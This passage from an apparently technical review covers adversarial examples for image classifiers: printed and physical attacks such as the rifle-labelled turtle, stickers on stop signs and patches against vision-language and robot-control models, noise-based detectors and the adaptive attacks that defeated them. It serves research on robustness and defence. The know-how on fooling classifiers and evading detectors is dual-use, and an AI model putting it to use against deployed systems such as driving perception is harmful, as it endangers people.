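A failure can also persist when the tester keeps the input fixed and retrains the network. In *Shapes are not enough*, Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026) tested this in particle physics, where researchers worry less about attackers than about unnoticed errors in their simulated training data. Their attack, CONSERVAttack, alters simulated collision events while nearly preserving the distribution of each measured quantity and the correlations between quantities, so the usual checks don't reveal the changes.

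They then trained detectors to tell altered events from clean ones. They repeated the training ten times with different random starting weights and looked at the clean events that the detectors wrongly flagged. If the flags were accidents of training, every clean event would have the same chance p of a flag in each run. Out of N events and R runs, the expected number with exactly k flags would be

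E_k = N · C(R, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)^(R−k)

where C(R, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of R. For 10,000 events, ten runs and p = 5%, about 105 events should have exactly three flags. If 200 do, chance is a very poor explanation. Bechtle and colleagues use a Poisson distribution to calculate how likely a count at least as high as the observed one would be, and they treat anything below 5% as significant.

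In one task, the networks distinguished jets (sprays of particles) produced by top quarks from jets produced by W bosons. Significantly more clean events than expected were flagged by exactly two, three or four of the ten detectors. Some clean events must therefore be more prone to false alarms than others, but the test doesn't identify them, because chance alone would also give some events three flags. A tester could do the same calculation with ten noisy variants of each image instead of ten detectors, to find out whether failures are concentrated in certain images.

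Altered events also tended to fool networks other than the one they were made for. On a second task, identifying Higgs boson events, they fooled separately trained networks of the same design about 70% of the time on average. That average is slightly high because it includes each network's own altered events. The result shows that these failures often persist when a network is retrained, but not whether they would persist if noise were added to the events.

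### Whether brittle failures count

A brittle failure may still be a real vulnerability. Rossolini, however, argues that standard attacks mostly exploit "brittle failure modes" that have limited relevance under realistic disturbances. Zhao likewise considers worst-case tests often unnecessary for large models in benign environments.

This is reasonable for accidental noise. A camera almost never records the same noise twice, so even if it once produces image A, the classifier has a 98.5% chance of getting the next frame right. But at 30 frames per second, the remaining 1.5% would still produce four or five errors during ten seconds in front of the same scene. Averaging the labels over a second would filter out these errors, but a system that brakes after a single wrong label would react to them. The engineer should therefore base the threshold on how much harm an isolated error does, and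 one half may be far too high.

A classifier sometimes receives exactly the same input again, even without an attacker. If a hospital stores a scan and runs the same classifier on it every year, a brittle failure on that scan will recur each time.

The inference does not hold if an attacker can choose the exact input and send it again, because image A then fools the classifier every time. Adding fresh random noise to each query usually makes the classifier get A right, but the attacker can keep trying until an attempt succeeds. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the "Nag Factor", a term from research on children who ask for something until their parents give in.

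If the classifier labels an input correctly with probability p on each query, it gets all N queries right with probability pᴺ. For image A, p is 98.5%. After 46 queries the attacker has an even chance of at least one misclassification, and after 200 queries the chance is 95%. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the network or improve the image between attempts.

Lucas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a classifier that takes a vote over noisy copies of an image. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and grouped the results into votes. When every query used new noise, accuracy against an attacker who repeated the query fell with the number of attempts, even with 100 copies per vote. Repetition made no difference when the noise was the same for every query, because the classifier then got each image either always right or always wrong.

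With fixed noise, an attacker gains nothing by repeating an input, but an input that is misclassified once will be misclassified on every later attempt. Fixed noise can also make other attacks easier. Lucas and colleagues tested a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to clean up noisy pictures. Its accuracy under a form of PGD was 88% with new noise each time and 67% with a single fixed noise pattern. Alternating between three fixed patterns restored the original accuracy.

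Baluta and colleagues raise the obvious objection to measuring the share of failing inputs: an attacker will use the weakest point, however rare it is. One of their replies concerns classifiers that label an image by a vote over noisy copies of it. Suppose one network's nearest error is far from the image, but the network mislabels most of the surrounding ball of inputs. A second network has a nearer error but is right almost everywhere else in the ball. The vote will label the image correctly with the second network but not with the first.

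Their other reply is that the share helps predict where attacks will succeed. They measured the largest distance at which PROVERO could certify a failing share below about 0.1%, and compared it with the distance at which PGD found an adversarial example. The correlation was 0.72 for a DenseNet on ImageNet and as high as 0.96 for one of the MNIST networks. Both replies are good reasons to measure how common failures are, but someone who has already found a rare failure can still exploit it.

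An attacker can rely on repeated attempts only if queries are easy to make and the risk of being caught is low. Both are true for a spammer with thousands of accounts, but not for someone whose account locks after three attempts. An attacker who has to print an image and hold it up to a camera can't submit exactly the same pixels twice, so he needs a persistent failure.

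## Adversarial examples built to survive random changes

Printing an image and photographing the print changes nearly every pixel. Researchers studying adversarial examples had mostly assumed that the attacker could send a file straight to the classifier, so until 2016 nobody knew whether small, carefully chosen changes would still fool a classifier after being photographed.

### Photographs of printed images

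Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed clean and adversarial ImageNet pictures on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone. They held the phone by hand, pointed roughly straight at the page, in ordinary indoor light. Software then used QR codes in the corners of each page to cut out the pictures and restore their original shape. They ran the cropped pictures through Inception v3, the network they had attacked.

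Their measure is the destruction rate, the share of adversarial images that the classifier gets right again after some change T. Let C(X) be 1 if the classifier labels X correctly and 0 otherwise, and let X′ be the adversarial version of X. Summing over all images,

d = Σ C(X) · (1 − C(X′)) · C(T(X′)) / Σ C(X) · (1 − C(X′))

The denominator counts the images on which the attack worked, and the numerator counts how many of those the classifier labels correctly after T is applied. If an attack fools the classifier on 80 images and the classifier labels 20 of them correctly after they are photographed, d is 25%. A switch from one wrong label to another doesn't count as destruction. With one photograph per image, the rate is only an average over images, so it can't be used to identify which failures persist.

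Kurakin and colleagues compared FGSM with two attacks that take many small steps. The basic iterative method is like PGD without the random start, and the least-likely class method moves towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability. For each setting, they tested 102 random images and another 102 chosen because the network classified the clean version correctly and the adversarial version incorrectly with at least 80% confidence.

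| Attack | Largest change per pixel, out of 255 | Destruction rate, random images | Destruction rate, selected images | Errors on clean photographs, selected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16 | 12.5% | 5.1% | 18.2% |
| FGSM | 2 | 61.1% | 49.5% | 11.1% |
| Basic iterative | 16 | 40.4% | 60.0% | 6.7% |
| Basic iterative | 2 | 71.7% | 80.8% | 6.1% |
| Least-likely class | 16 | 72.2% | 87.5% | 4.2% |
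| Least-likely class | 2 | 82.1% | 93.1% | 7.8% |

FGSM's crude changes survived being photographed far better than the finer changes made by iterative attacks. Rossolini later found a similar pattern with directional perturbation risk. Selecting only images that the network confidently misclassified raised the survival rate for FGSM but lowered it for the iterative attacks, so confidence in a wrong label is poor evidence that the failure will persist. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks reach high confidence by tuning exact pixel values, which photographing the image alters.

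The last column matters because photography alone causes some errors. In the bottom row, the network mislabelled 6.9% of the adversarial photographs and 7.8% of the clean ones, so the attack no longer had a measurable effect. Without the clean photographs, a tester might have attributed the 6.9% to the attack.

### Distance and angle

Straightening and cropping every picture removes most of the effect of the camera's position. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a car sees a road sign from many distances and angles. They altered photographs of stop signs to fool YOLO, a detector (a program that finds and labels the objects in a scene). They then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. For an iterative attack, the destruction rate rose from 32% at 0.5 metres to 86% at 1.5 metres.

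Lu and colleagues also drove towards larger printed signs with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and detected it correctly in the rest. They concluded that a majority vote over recent frames would protect a car. They thought adversarial examples might prove "a curiosity with little practical impact" unless someone could build ones that worked from most viewpoints.

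The evidence for this was fairly weak. At 1.5 metres YOLO detected only 28% of the unaltered signs, so an attack had few detections left to prevent. Greater distance also didn't always weaken the attacks. For FGSM signs made to fool a separate traffic-sign classifier, the destruction rate fell from 70% at 0.5 metres to 22% at 1.5 metres, probably because those changes were coarser and more visible from a distance. More importantly, none of these attacks accounted for the camera's movement. An attacker who knows that the camera will move can include the movement in the search.

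### Averaging over transformations

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, did this with a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker chooses a distribution T of transformations t, such as rotations, changes of size and camera noise, and looks for a single image x′ that maximises

E over t ∼ T of [ log P( y′ | t(x′) ) − λ · d( t(x′), t(x) ) ]

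Here P( y′ | t(x′) ) is the probability the classifier gives the attacker's chosen label y′ after the transformation. The distance d measures how different the altered and original images look after the same transformation, and λ sets how heavily that difference counts. At every step, the method draws new transformations, computes the gradient through each one and moves the image in the average direction.

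Averaging over random changes affects which image an attack selects. Suppose there are four camera angles and two candidate images that look equally close to the original. Image P has a 99% probability of getting the attacker's label from the front and 1% from each of the other angles, while image Q has a 60% probability from every angle. An attack that uses only the front view selects P. The average log-probability is about −3.5 for P and −0.5 for Q, so EOT selects Q.

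Athalye and colleagues made adversarial versions of 1,000 ImageNet pictures and tested each under 1,000 new random transformations, including rotations of up to 22.5° and Gaussian noise. On average, Inception v3 gave the attacker's label to 96.4% of the transformed adversarial pictures and the correct label to 0.9%. It labelled 70.0% of the transformed originals correctly. The 96.4% is a local failure rate that counts only the attacker's label, so their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), is in effect a search for persistent failures.

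For solid objects, "Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" keeps the shape fixed and searches for a surface colour pattern. In a simple model of the object from a fixed viewpoint, each pixel of the image is a weighted sum of the pattern's pixels plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute. The transformations covered every rotation, different lighting and backgrounds, and errors in the 3D printer's colours. The researchers printed a turtle meant to be classified as a rifle and a baseball meant to be classified as an espresso, then took 100 photographs of each from many viewpoints.

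| Object | Attacker's label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The network labelled the unaltered copies correctly every time. The turtle is a persistent failure whether we count only the target label or any wrong label. The network labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59 of 100 photographs, which gives an interval of 49% to 69%. At a threshold of one half, the baseball result is therefore undecided if only "espresso" counts, but persistent if any wrong label does. These intervals are rough because the photographers walked around the objects instead of choosing viewpoints at random.

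Two objects are enough to show that such examples exist, but too few to estimate how often an attacker would succeed. In simulation, the average success rate across 200 combinations of object and label was 83.4%, with some far lower. Making an example survive a wider range of transformations generally requires a more visible change to the object. EOT gives no guarantee for views outside the range the attacker chose.

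### Stickers on road signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, also averaged over viewing conditions, but combined artificial transformations with real photographs of signs taken from different distances and angles. They confined the changes to a few black and white stickers that resembled graffiti, and penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce.

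A traffic-sign classifier classified the stickered stop sign as "Speed Limit 45" at all 15 combinations of distance and angle in a stationary test. In footage from a moving car, it made the same error in 84.8% of the sampled frames. On another classifier, a similar attack produced the target label in 80% of the stationary positions and 87.5% of the frames from a moving car.

In these tests Eykholt and colleagues cropped every picture to the sign by hand. When they instead used randomly placed crops that still contained most of the sign, one classifier gave the attacker's label only 70% of the time and the other only 60%. The classifiers were still wrong 90% and 100% of the time, respectively.

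Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) then ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same pictures and videos in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues argued that close cropping and resizing for a classifier cancel most of the effect of distance and angle, whereas a detector draws its boxes less exactly, so the pattern shifts around inside them. The result is a good reason not to extend the classifier results to detectors. But Eykholt and colleagues had designed the stickers for other networks, so the test can't separate the effect of loose boxes from that of changing the network.

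### Regions where every variant fails

EOT produces images that the classifier mislabels in most sampled variants. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues, 2020) presents PARADE, a method that instead looks for a whole region in which every image gets the wrong label. The region is a box, meaning each pixel has its own range of allowed values.

1. Collect adversarial examples with an ordinary attack and fit a box around them.
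2. Use a verifier, a program that proves facts about a network, to compute a lower bound on the wrong label's lead over every other label anywhere in the box.
3. If the bound is positive, stop, because every image in the box gets the wrong label.
4. Otherwise shrink the box to improve the bound, keeping the ranges as wide as possible overall, and return to step 2.

For pixel changes, PARADE found a region in 193 of 194 cases. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, a typical region contained about 10⁵⁷³ images. This number is less impressive than it looks, because choosing freely between two values at 1,903 of an image's 3,072 positions produces just as many. For rotations and similar changes, the region consists of ranges for parameters such as angle and scale.

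Inside such a region the local failure rate is 100%, whatever distribution the variants come from. To compare this with sampling, Dimitrov and colleagues used an extension of EOT to find 24 regions of rotation, scaling and shear in which at least 90% of sampled variants of a handwritten digit failed (95.5% on average). They then looked at a smaller box, with sides one tenth as long, in the corner of each region closest to the original image. In 14 of the 24 boxes fewer than half the variants failed, and in 9 of those 14 none did.

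With three ranges, such a corner is a thousandth of the region. A sample of 200 variants has about an 82% chance of missing it, and even a corner with no failures barely affects the average. But the corner contains the mildest changes, which may be the most common in practice.

Verifiers that produce such proofs don't yet scale to ImageNet networks, and the largest network in the experiments had about 62,000 neurons. A proof also covers only one network and only the changes in the box.

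### Physical tests on recent models

Later physical attacks have targeted models that combine vision with language. *PhysPatch* (2025) describes printed patches made with EOT to attack multimodal models for driving. In photographs of 10 real scenes, they succeeded more often than earlier kinds of patch. In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026), researchers shone patterns of light on real objects and counted the video frames that the models misclassified. The attack worked better on EVA-CLIP and OpenCLIP than on OpenAI's CLIP, although all three match pictures with descriptions in a similar way. *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) includes infrared pictures of people that a version of CLIP labelled "zebra" or "giraffe" once a patch was present. These are selected examples, so they don't give a failure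 rate.

The figures for attacks on robots are clearer. According to *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), a patch cut a robot-control model's task completion rate from 98.25% to 5.75% in a simulated setting, but only to 40.25% in the setting described as physical. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports a smaller gap for an attack without access to the model's internals. On a standard set of robot tasks, the attack's success rate was 86.0% with simulated patches and 79.3% with physical ones. The same measure was 39.5% with a harmless patch and 23.5% with no patch, so the attack accounts for only part of those rates. The researchers also put a printed patch in front of a real robot arm's camera. The arm stopped, resumed its task when they removed the patch, and stopped again when they put it back.

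*A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) excludes ordinary failures by scoring a patch only on images where the model still finds the object behind a plain grey patch. Photographing the clean images serves the same purpose. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) acknowledges that its tests were mainly digital and didn't fully account for sensor noise, lighting or camera angle.

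An attack that persistently fools a model may still fail against a complete product. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that existing attacks worked 100% of the time against some functions of commercial systems, but much less often than expected overall. A likely reason is that many of these systems store the locations of signs they have detected. Suppose an attack hides a stop sign in 85% of frames. It would easily fool a system that takes a majority vote across frames, but if one correct frame is enough for the car to store the sign, the attack has to work in every frame. The chance of that is about 4% over 20 independent frames, though it is higher in practice because neighbouring frames resemble each other. Storing detections would also help an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there.

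### From one kind of change to another

A bound limits how much an adversarial example's persistence can fall when the perturbation distribution changes. Suppose the example loses its wrong label in 4.5% of variants. If a new distribution makes no variant more than c times as likely as before, the example loses its wrong label in at most 4.5c% of the new variants. Restricting the test to any half of a uniformly sampled region gives c = 2 and a limit of 9%. For the corners that Dimitrov and colleagues examined, c is 1,000, so the limit is above 100% and rules nothing out. If the new distribution produces variants that the old one never did, the bound doesn't apply, and persistence can only be determined by experiment.

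Kurakin and colleagues applied artificial changes to 1,000 images. Changing the brightness or contrast destroyed under 5% of the adversarial examples made by FGSM and the basic iterative method, but blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80 or 90% of those made by iterative attacks.

Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), who had previously doubted physical attacks, provide the most informative comparison in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They used frames from videos of stop signs to design three patterns that keep Faster R-CNN from detecting a sign at many distances and angles. They added the patterns to video frames digitally, then printed them, stuck them on a real sign and drove past.

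| Pattern | Sign detected, pattern added digitally | Sign detected, printed pattern | Ordinary sign nearby detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 110 frames (1%) | 121 of 185 (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
| 2 | 10 of 110 (9%) | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| 3, the most extreme | 1 of 40 (3%) | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

All three patterns persisted across digital views, but only the most extreme one clearly worked in print. Lu and colleagues suspected that the camera, the printer and the lighting caused the difference. The ordinary sign was smaller than the altered one and therefore probably harder to detect, so the comparison may somewhat understate the attacks' effect.

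The digital patterns did survive another change that their designers hadn't included, which was halving a frame's resolution and then restoring its size. After this change, the detector found all 10 signs altered for a single image, but for the three patterns designed for many views it found only 8 of 110, 18 of 110 and 1 of 40. An attack that has to work from far away can't rely on fine detail, so it makes sense that it would survive blurring too.

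Changes of distance and angle don't imitate printing errors. Athalye and colleagues also included errors in colour and lighting in their search, and their two objects still fooled the classifier once printed. An attacker whose example will be printed and photographed should do the same, and a tester who wants to know whether a digital failure will survive this process has to print the image and photograph it.

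## Detecting adversarial inputs by their instability

Someone who runs a classifier doesn't know the correct label of an incoming image, but can still add noise to the image and check whether the classifier's label changes. Of the 200 noisy copies of image A, 197 got a different label from A, which suggests that something is wrong. A detector can flag any input whose label or scores change too much when noise is added. It would flag image A, but probably not image B, because B's noisy copies mostly keep the same wrong label.

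A detector's detection rate is the share of adversarial examples it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. A detector that flags 20% of all inputs at random has a rate of about 20% for both, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate.

### Score differences under noise

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, look at how noise shifts the scores, even if the label stays the same. When they added noise to adversarial examples, the correct class gained on the wrong one but on average never overtook it. A vote over noisy copies would therefore miss many adversarial examples that the scores reveal. (Bell and colleagues' persistence, by contrast, depends only on labels.)

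Let y be the label the classifier gives to x, let i be any other class, and let η be random noise. The statistic is the change in the gap between the two scores:

gᵢ(x, η) = [ zᵢ(x + η) − z_y(x + η) ] − [ zᵢ(x) − z_y(x) ]

The detector works as follows.

1. For every pair of classes y and i, record the mean and standard deviation of gᵢ on clean training images of class y.
2. For an incoming image, compute gᵢ on many noisy copies, subtract the recorded mean, divide by the recorded standard deviation, and average the results.
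3. Flag the image if the average for any class i reaches the threshold for that pair. The thresholds keep the false-alarm rate at a chosen level, such as 1%.
4. To correct a flagged image, return the class whose average exceeds its threshold by the most.

Suppose an altered image of a 3 scores 5.0 for "8" and 3.0 for "3", and its noisy copies average 4.2 and 3.7. The score for "3" minus the score for "8" rises from −2.0 to −0.5, a change of 1.5. If noise changes this difference by 0.2 on average for clean 8s, with a standard deviation of 0.4, the standardised value is (1.5 − 0.2)/0.4 = 3.25. With a threshold of 2.5, the detector flags the image and suggests "3", even though "8" still has the highest average score across the noisy copies.

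Roth and colleagues reported detecting 94 to 99% of PGD attacks on three CIFAR-10 networks and over 99% on five ImageNet networks, with false-alarm rates of 0.2 to 1.9%. A more elaborate correction step, trained on adversarial examples, raised the best CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack from 2.6% to 92.7% and hardly changed its accuracy on clean images.

Roth and colleagues found that their adversarial examples were slightly farther from the nearest decision boundary than clean images, at an average ℓ2 distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27, so the detector does not simply pick out images close to the boundary. They describe an adversarial example as sitting in a cone surrounded by the correct class, so that most sideways steps lead back towards that class.

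Even a false-alarm rate of 1% can be a problem if attacks are rare. If 100 of a million images are adversarial, a detector with a 99% detection rate catches 99 of them but also flags about 10,000 clean images, so only about 1% of the flagged images are adversarial.

Roth and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the detector and looked for input changes that worked well on average under the detector's noise. The detection rate on the best CIFAR-10 network fell to 71.4%, with a false-alarm rate of 4.5%. They concluded that even an attacker aware of the defence couldn't evade it.

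### Noise and attack steps combined

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, accept that an attacker can make an image stable under noise, so their detector adds a test that such an image should fail.

The detector measures whether an input's label is stable under random noise and how many attack steps it takes to change that label. Clean images are stable under noise but only a few attack steps away from another label. An adversarial example just across the boundary fails the noise test. If the attacker pushes it deeper into the wrong region to make it stable, changing its label again takes more attack steps.

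- It adds Gaussian noise and sums the absolute changes in the class probabilities. If two classes go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the sum is 0.6.
- It runs an attack on the incoming image and counts the steps needed to change the label, once towards a chosen class and once towards any other class.

The detector flags the image if any of these numbers is above its threshold, so being easy to attack counts as a sign that an image is genuine. The detector is therefore hard to use with a classifier that resists attacks, since clean images would also take many steps to attack.

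On ImageNet, the detector caught at least 97.6% of adversarial images at a false-alarm rate of 5% when the attacker didn't know about it and changed each pixel by at most 0.03. Yu and colleagues then tested attackers with full knowledge and a limit of 0.1, which often leaves visible distortion. The worst detection rate was 49%, at a false-alarm rate of 20%. The noise test alone fell to 6.6%, and the count of steps towards a chosen class alone fell to 20.5%, about what flagging images at random would achieve.

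Combining the tests clearly helped, but the detector still missed half of the attacks while rejecting one clean image in five. It also took about five seconds per clean image, while the noise test took less than a tenth of a second. Results on CIFAR-10 were somewhat worse, and Yu and colleagues advise against using the method where clean images are less stable under noise or farther from the boundary.

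### Random changes as a correction

A defender may prefer to recover the correct label instead of rejecting the input. In *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, Cao and Gong (2017) label an input by a vote among the classifier's predictions at random nearby points. Randomized smoothing later added a proved guarantee to this kind of vote.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, apply one random change per query, resizing the image by a random amount and placing it at a random position inside a border. The classifier needs no retraining. In one experiment they placed an image 330 pixels wide in a frame of 331, which allows four positions. Adversarial examples that an iterative attack had made for one position were much less effective at the others, while those from single-step attacks usually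 still worked. Kurakin and colleagues had seen the same contrast in photographs of printed images. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), random resizing combined with a network trained on adversarial examples came second in the contest's defence track.

In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tried several other changes, including JPEG compression and rebuilding the image from small patches. Their best defence stopped 60% of strong attacks by attackers who knew the network but not the defence, and 90% of strong black-box attacks.

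### What adaptive attacks found

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors and concluded that the properties people thought were intrinsic to adversarial examples are not. Many of the detectors failed even when the attacker didn't know which one was in use. One of the more durable ones measured how much a network's outputs vary when some of its units are switched off at random. Roth and colleagues note that an adaptive attack still fooled it 98% of the time on CIFAR-10.

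In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradients that are useless to a standard attack. Random resizing has this effect because the gradient changes from one query to the next. Adaptive attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0% for both random resizing and the defence of Guo and colleagues, though Guo and colleagues' original figures were for attackers with less knowledge.

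Like the Gaussian noise that Ford and colleagues used, random draws from a norm ball can help expose such defences. If 100,000 draws turn up an adversarial example where a gradient attack found none, the gradient attack isn't working properly, so high accuracy under that attack is not evidence of robustness.

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive evaluation by their designers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues chose thirteen such defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them. These included the two noise-based detectors described above, as well as ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. The table compares the designers' tests with later evaluations.

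| Defence | Measure | Designers' test | Later evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | Accuracy, ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| ME-Net | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net, trained on attacks | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 32% |
| Score differences under noise | Detection rate, CIFAR-10 | 71.4% | 0% |

ME-Net seemed to make the underlying network somewhat more robust. But a network of the same design trained on attacks without ME-Net kept over 40% accuracy, so adding ME-Net to that training lowered accuracy.

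In the evaluation of Yu and colleagues' detector, two versions of PGD that normally give almost the same result succeeded 8.5% and 32% of the time. A careful reader could have taken this difference as a warning. Tramèr and colleagues traced the gap to the designers' own PGD code, which left out a standard step and so weakened the attack.

Another of the thirteen defences draws random numbers each time it classifies an image. This randomness alone caused it to mislabel unaltered test images 5 to 10% of the time, which makes it vulnerable to the repeated attempts that Lucas and colleagues studied.

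Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had independently broken the score-difference test. They reproduced its high detection rates against a standard attack, then created adversarial examples whose scores behaved like those of clean images. The test detected at most 2.2% of these examples at a false-alarm rate of 5%, so it flagged them less often than clean images.

They then tried to repair the detector by training a small neural network on the new adversarial examples. It detected 62.7% of them, but only 1.7% once the attacker took it into account. After 25 rounds of attacking the network and retraining it on the results, it detected 83.1% of the earlier kind of example and 2.9% of fresh ones made to evade it. These detection rates are also at a 5% false-alarm rate.

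### Why stability fails as a test

Instability is a side effect of how standard attacks search for adversarial inputs. Some stop just across the decision boundary, and others continue until the wrong class has an unusually large lead, which shrinks under noise. Both leave detectable patterns in the score differences, but an attack can fool the classifier without doing either. Roth and colleagues tested adversarial images that they had made more stable, but this left the wrong class with an abnormally large lead, so their detector still caught most of them.

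Once a defender uses stability as the criterion, an attacker can optimise for it by searching for an image that is both mislabelled and stable. A norm ball in thousands of dimensions usually contains many such images. Hosseini and colleagues evaded the detector without needing a larger change than usual, fooling the classifier more than 99% of the time within the standard limit of 8/255. The printed turtle was also stable, keeping its wrong label through changes far larger than a detector's noise.

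Yu and colleagues reasonably answered this by choosing two criteria that conflict. Their measurements showed that improving one made the other worse. But clean images satisfy both, so the conflict can't be absolute.

It is less clear how well a noise-based detector would work on a classifier made robust by training on attacks. Tramèr and colleagues point out that it is hard to give an altered image the scores of another class on such a classifier, and they leave the detector's performance as an open question.

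### From detection to classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that detecting a tampered image and identifying what it originally showed are closer in difficulty than they seem, at least if computing time is unlimited.

A detector here is a classifier that can also answer "reject". It is robust around a clean image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of x. Tramèr shows how to turn any detector that is robust at distance ε into an ordinary classifier that is robust at distance ε/2.

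1. Run the detector on the incoming image, and return its label if it gives one.
2. If it rejects the image, search all inputs within ε/2 of that image for one that it accepts, and return the label of that input.
3. If there is none, return a random label.

Suppose ε is 8/255 and an attacker has moved a clean image x by at most 4/255. The search region then contains x, which the detector accepts, so the search will find at least one accepted input. Any input it finds is at most 4/255 from the altered image, and so at most 8/255 from x. The detector doesn't mislabel anything that close to x, so the returned label is correct. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

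For a neural network, searching thousands of dimensions for an accepted input can take an impractical amount of computation, so the result doesn't provide a usable classifier. It also doesn't prove that good detectors are impossible. But the construction needs no retraining or extra data, and Tramèr argues that the main obstacle to robust classifiers appears to be data, not computing time. If so, a claim of robust detection at 8/255 should be as surprising as a claim of robust classification at 4/255.

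To compare published detectors with classifiers, Tramèr subtracts the false-alarm rate, the share of attacks missed and the ordinary error rate from 100%. For 12 of 14 detectors, the result implied a classifier more robust than any then known. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to reach 75% at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9, when the best classifier reached only 30% at half that distance. For Yu and colleagues' detector, the result is only about 7%, compared with 5% for the best classifier.

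Roth and colleagues' detector was one of the two that passed this check. Its claim implied 66%, below the best classifier's 79%, but adaptive attacks reduced its detection rate to zero. The check gives reason to doubt implausible claims, but it can miss plausible ones that are wrong.

The theorem also holds in reverse, so a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε, again with an impractical search. This closely matches proved results on CIFAR-10, where the best classifier had a proved accuracy of 39% at 4/255 and a detector had 37% at 8/255. But the argument needs a proper distance between images, so it doesn't cover attacks with stickers or patches, which are limited by the size of the altered area.

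### Detectors from 2026

Researchers still propose new detectors, and they now routinely test them against adaptive attacks. *USAD* (2026) presents a statistical detector and tests it against an attacker with full access to both the classifier and the detector. *GraphRectify* (2026) adapts a detector built for one network to work on another. It acknowledges that adaptive attacks often bypass detectors that look reliable, and its final evaluation uses attacks aimed at both the classifier and the detector.

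*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also tests its detector against an attacker who knows about it. The detector was trained only on PGD examples and still did well on four other attacks. That is useful against an attacker who relies on standard tools, but Roth and colleagues' detector also did well on attacks it hadn't been calibrated for.

Given what happened to the thirteen defences of 2020, tests by a detector's own designers can't settle whether it will last. *GraphRectify* and the vision-language detector appeared in October 2026, so other researchers have had almost no time to attack them. Tramèr's check is a quicker first test, but it needs a false-alarm rate and a detection rate at a stated distance. The vision-language paper instead reports its results on standard attacks as ROC-AUC, the probability that the detector scores a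 random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Tramèr found that ROC-AUC alone gives no useful bound.

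## Training on random noise and training on attacks

A developer who knows that a classifier fails can retrain it instead of trying to detect the inputs that fool it. Retraining on random noise fixes many of the failures that random testing finds but barely protects against attacks. Retraining on attacks usually makes a classifier more robust to noise too, but also less accurate on unaltered inputs.

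### Three training objectives

Ordinary training adjusts a classifier's weights θ to lower the average loss L(θ, x, y) over training images x with correct labels y. To make the classifier more robust, the developer also adds a change δ to each image and keeps its label the same.

Noise augmentation lowers the average loss over random changes:

minimise E over (x, y) of E over δ [ L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

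In practice, training on random noise usually means making one new random change to each image on each pass through the data. It takes hardly any longer than ordinary training.

Adversarial training lowers the worst loss in the norm ball:

minimise E over (x, y) of max over δ in the ball [ L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so the developer runs an attack such as PGD on every training image and trains on the altered images. Mądry and colleagues trained their attack-resistant networks this way.

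Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, proposed something in between, which lowers the average loss over the worst random changes:

minimise E over (x, y) of CVaR_ρ [ L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

CVaR stands for conditional value at risk, a measure from finance. *Statistical Learning with Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) defines it as the average of the worst fraction of the losses. Here ρ is that fraction.

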